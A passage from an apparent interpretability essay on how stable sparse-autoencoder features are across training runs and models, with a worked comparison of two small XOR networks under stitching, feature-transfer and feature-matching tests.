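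Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen by simulating activity built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found the other 80 almost every time, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many sets of directions describe a plane equally well. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether this accounts for all the unstable features in GPT-2.

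Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic. In their theory, a model builds its representations from a fixed set of "atomic" features, and larger autoencoders recover more of them, starting with the most common. They tested it on two models that turn text into vectors, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. About 70% of the directions in autoencoders with 4,096 features had a match in every larger one, up to 131,072 features. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions.

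The theory applies only when every small set of atomic directions is clearly linearly independent. Three directions in one plane never are, so the theory doesn't cover the simulation with 20 features in a plane. If real networks contain many such groups, larger autoencoders won't converge on one set of features for them.

Peng and colleagues also compared the two models with each other. They matched features by how strongly their activity correlated across texts, because directions in different models have no common coordinates. Of the 131,072 features for each model, about 11,000 (8%) had a match at a correlation threshold of 0.7, and about 27,000 (21%) at 0.5. The models may still share some of the remaining features, because even within one model, autoencoders an eighth of that size, trained on different texts, matched on only 22% to 61% of features at 0.7.

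To compare two networks, one therefore has to measure how much autoencoders trained on the same network differ, and subtract that variation. Suppose autoencoders match on 75% of features when both come from one network, and on 60% when they come from two. Differences between the networks then account for only 15 percentage points of the mismatch, because the other 25 would be missing even between identical networks. The single-network baseline has to use the same size and type of autoencoder and the same matching rule as the comparison between networks. A simpler alternative is to compare only the features that are stable across autoencoders within each network.

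Unstable features can be simple. In GPT-2, automatic descriptions of them mentioned substrings three times as often as descriptions of stable features did. Recurrence across autoencoder seeds therefore doesn't measure a feature's complexity, and it gives no direct evidence about whether nonlinear features vary between runs.

### What the tests report for two XOR networks

The small XOR networks A and B show how these methods differ. A's hidden units respond to "neither bit is on" and "both are on", while B's respond to "only X" and "only Y". The results below follow from the definitions, assuming ideal training and with A as the sender wherever direction matters.

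| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Stitching, task training | Full accuracy |
| Stitching, direct matching | Full accuracy, but only a third of B's variance matched |
| Synthetic-input stitching, four inputs only | Full agreement |
| Synthetic-input stitching, any values from 0 to 1 | Output of ½ for 01 and 10, where B gives 1 |
| Transfer of XOR | Succeeds in both directions |
| Transfer of "both bits are on" | Fails in B |
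| Matching of sparse features | No matches |

B's readout adds its two units, so a connector only has to make their sum equal XOR. Direct matching happens to do this because A gives 01 and 10 the same pattern, and the best available prediction for both is the average of B's two patterns, (½, ½). B never produces this pattern itself, but the two values still add up to 1. The stitched network therefore classifies both inputs correctly, and the mismatch shows up only in the matching error.

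The synthetic inputs don't help when there are only four possible inputs. A gives 01 and 10 the same pattern, but B gives them the same output, so the connector still learns the right outputs. With continuous inputs, A gives the same pattern to every point where X + Y = 1, while B's output on that line is |X − Y|, which runs from 1 at the ends to 0 in the middle. If the synthetic inputs are spread evenly along the line, a connector fitted by least squares learns the average, ½. The test then detects a real difference between the networks, but it is a difference in how they treat inputs outside the original task.

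XOR transfers perfectly once both layers are centered, because it lies along one direction in each. Transferring the by-products, X + Y in A and X − Y in B, is uninformative because they don't affect the output. An intervention can reveal the difference between the networks only if it tests an intermediate variable, such as "both bits are on". A has a separate unit for this variable. When the target input is 01, copying that unit's value from a run on 11 changes A's answer to 0, and copying it from a run on 00 leaves the answer at 1. B has the same hidden pattern for 11 and 00, so copying from either gives the same answer, which must be wrong in one of the two cases.

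The sparsest autoencoder for each layer would recover its two units. Each of the four units is active for a different one of the four inputs, so any unit of A has a correlation of −⅓ with any unit of B, and no features match. The comparison shows that the intermediate steps differ but misses the XOR that both layers contain, because XOR is the sum of two features in each dictionary rather than a single feature.

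### What would justify a claim of shared structure

Only a combination of tests, chosen to fit the claim, can correctly separate what A and B share from what they don't.

To support the claim that networks A and B share a feature such as XOR, researchers would transfer the feature in both directions and check that each network's answer changes as it should. The inputs should include cases where the feature disagrees with easier features that usually accompany it, because otherwise the transfer might move one of those instead. Untrained networks should fail the same test.

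Two layers can have a feature in common and otherwise differ, so a claim that they share a representation needs a second test. This test would fit a linear map from each layer to the other and report how much of the activity each map predicts on new inputs, with separate results for directions with little variance. Stitching is useful here mainly as a check for failure. A and B fail the regression test because each map predicts only a third of the variance.

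Claiming that networks share an algorithm requires the same evidence for the intermediate steps. For the parity of four bits, the candidate steps are the six XORs of two bits and the four XORs of three, and one could test for each of them in every layer of every run. The transfer should use a single dimension. Otherwise, a layer that only stores W and X separately would pass a test for W⊕X, because both bits would be transferred. If one run passes for W⊕X and another only for W⊕Y, they compute the same output through different intermediate steps. Regression on all the input patterns can't identify these steps. Researchers can find them by reverse-engineering the networks by hand, as the work on modular addition did, but they have managed this only for small networks.

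In a large model, researchers could use sparse autoencoders to find candidate steps. A sensible procedure would be to keep the features that recur across autoencoder seeds, match them between networks by their activity, and then transfer the matched ones. This would favour frequent, easily isolated features. A hard feature that one network computes in several overlapping pieces might never become a candidate, and its absence would not be evidence for or against the networks sharing it.
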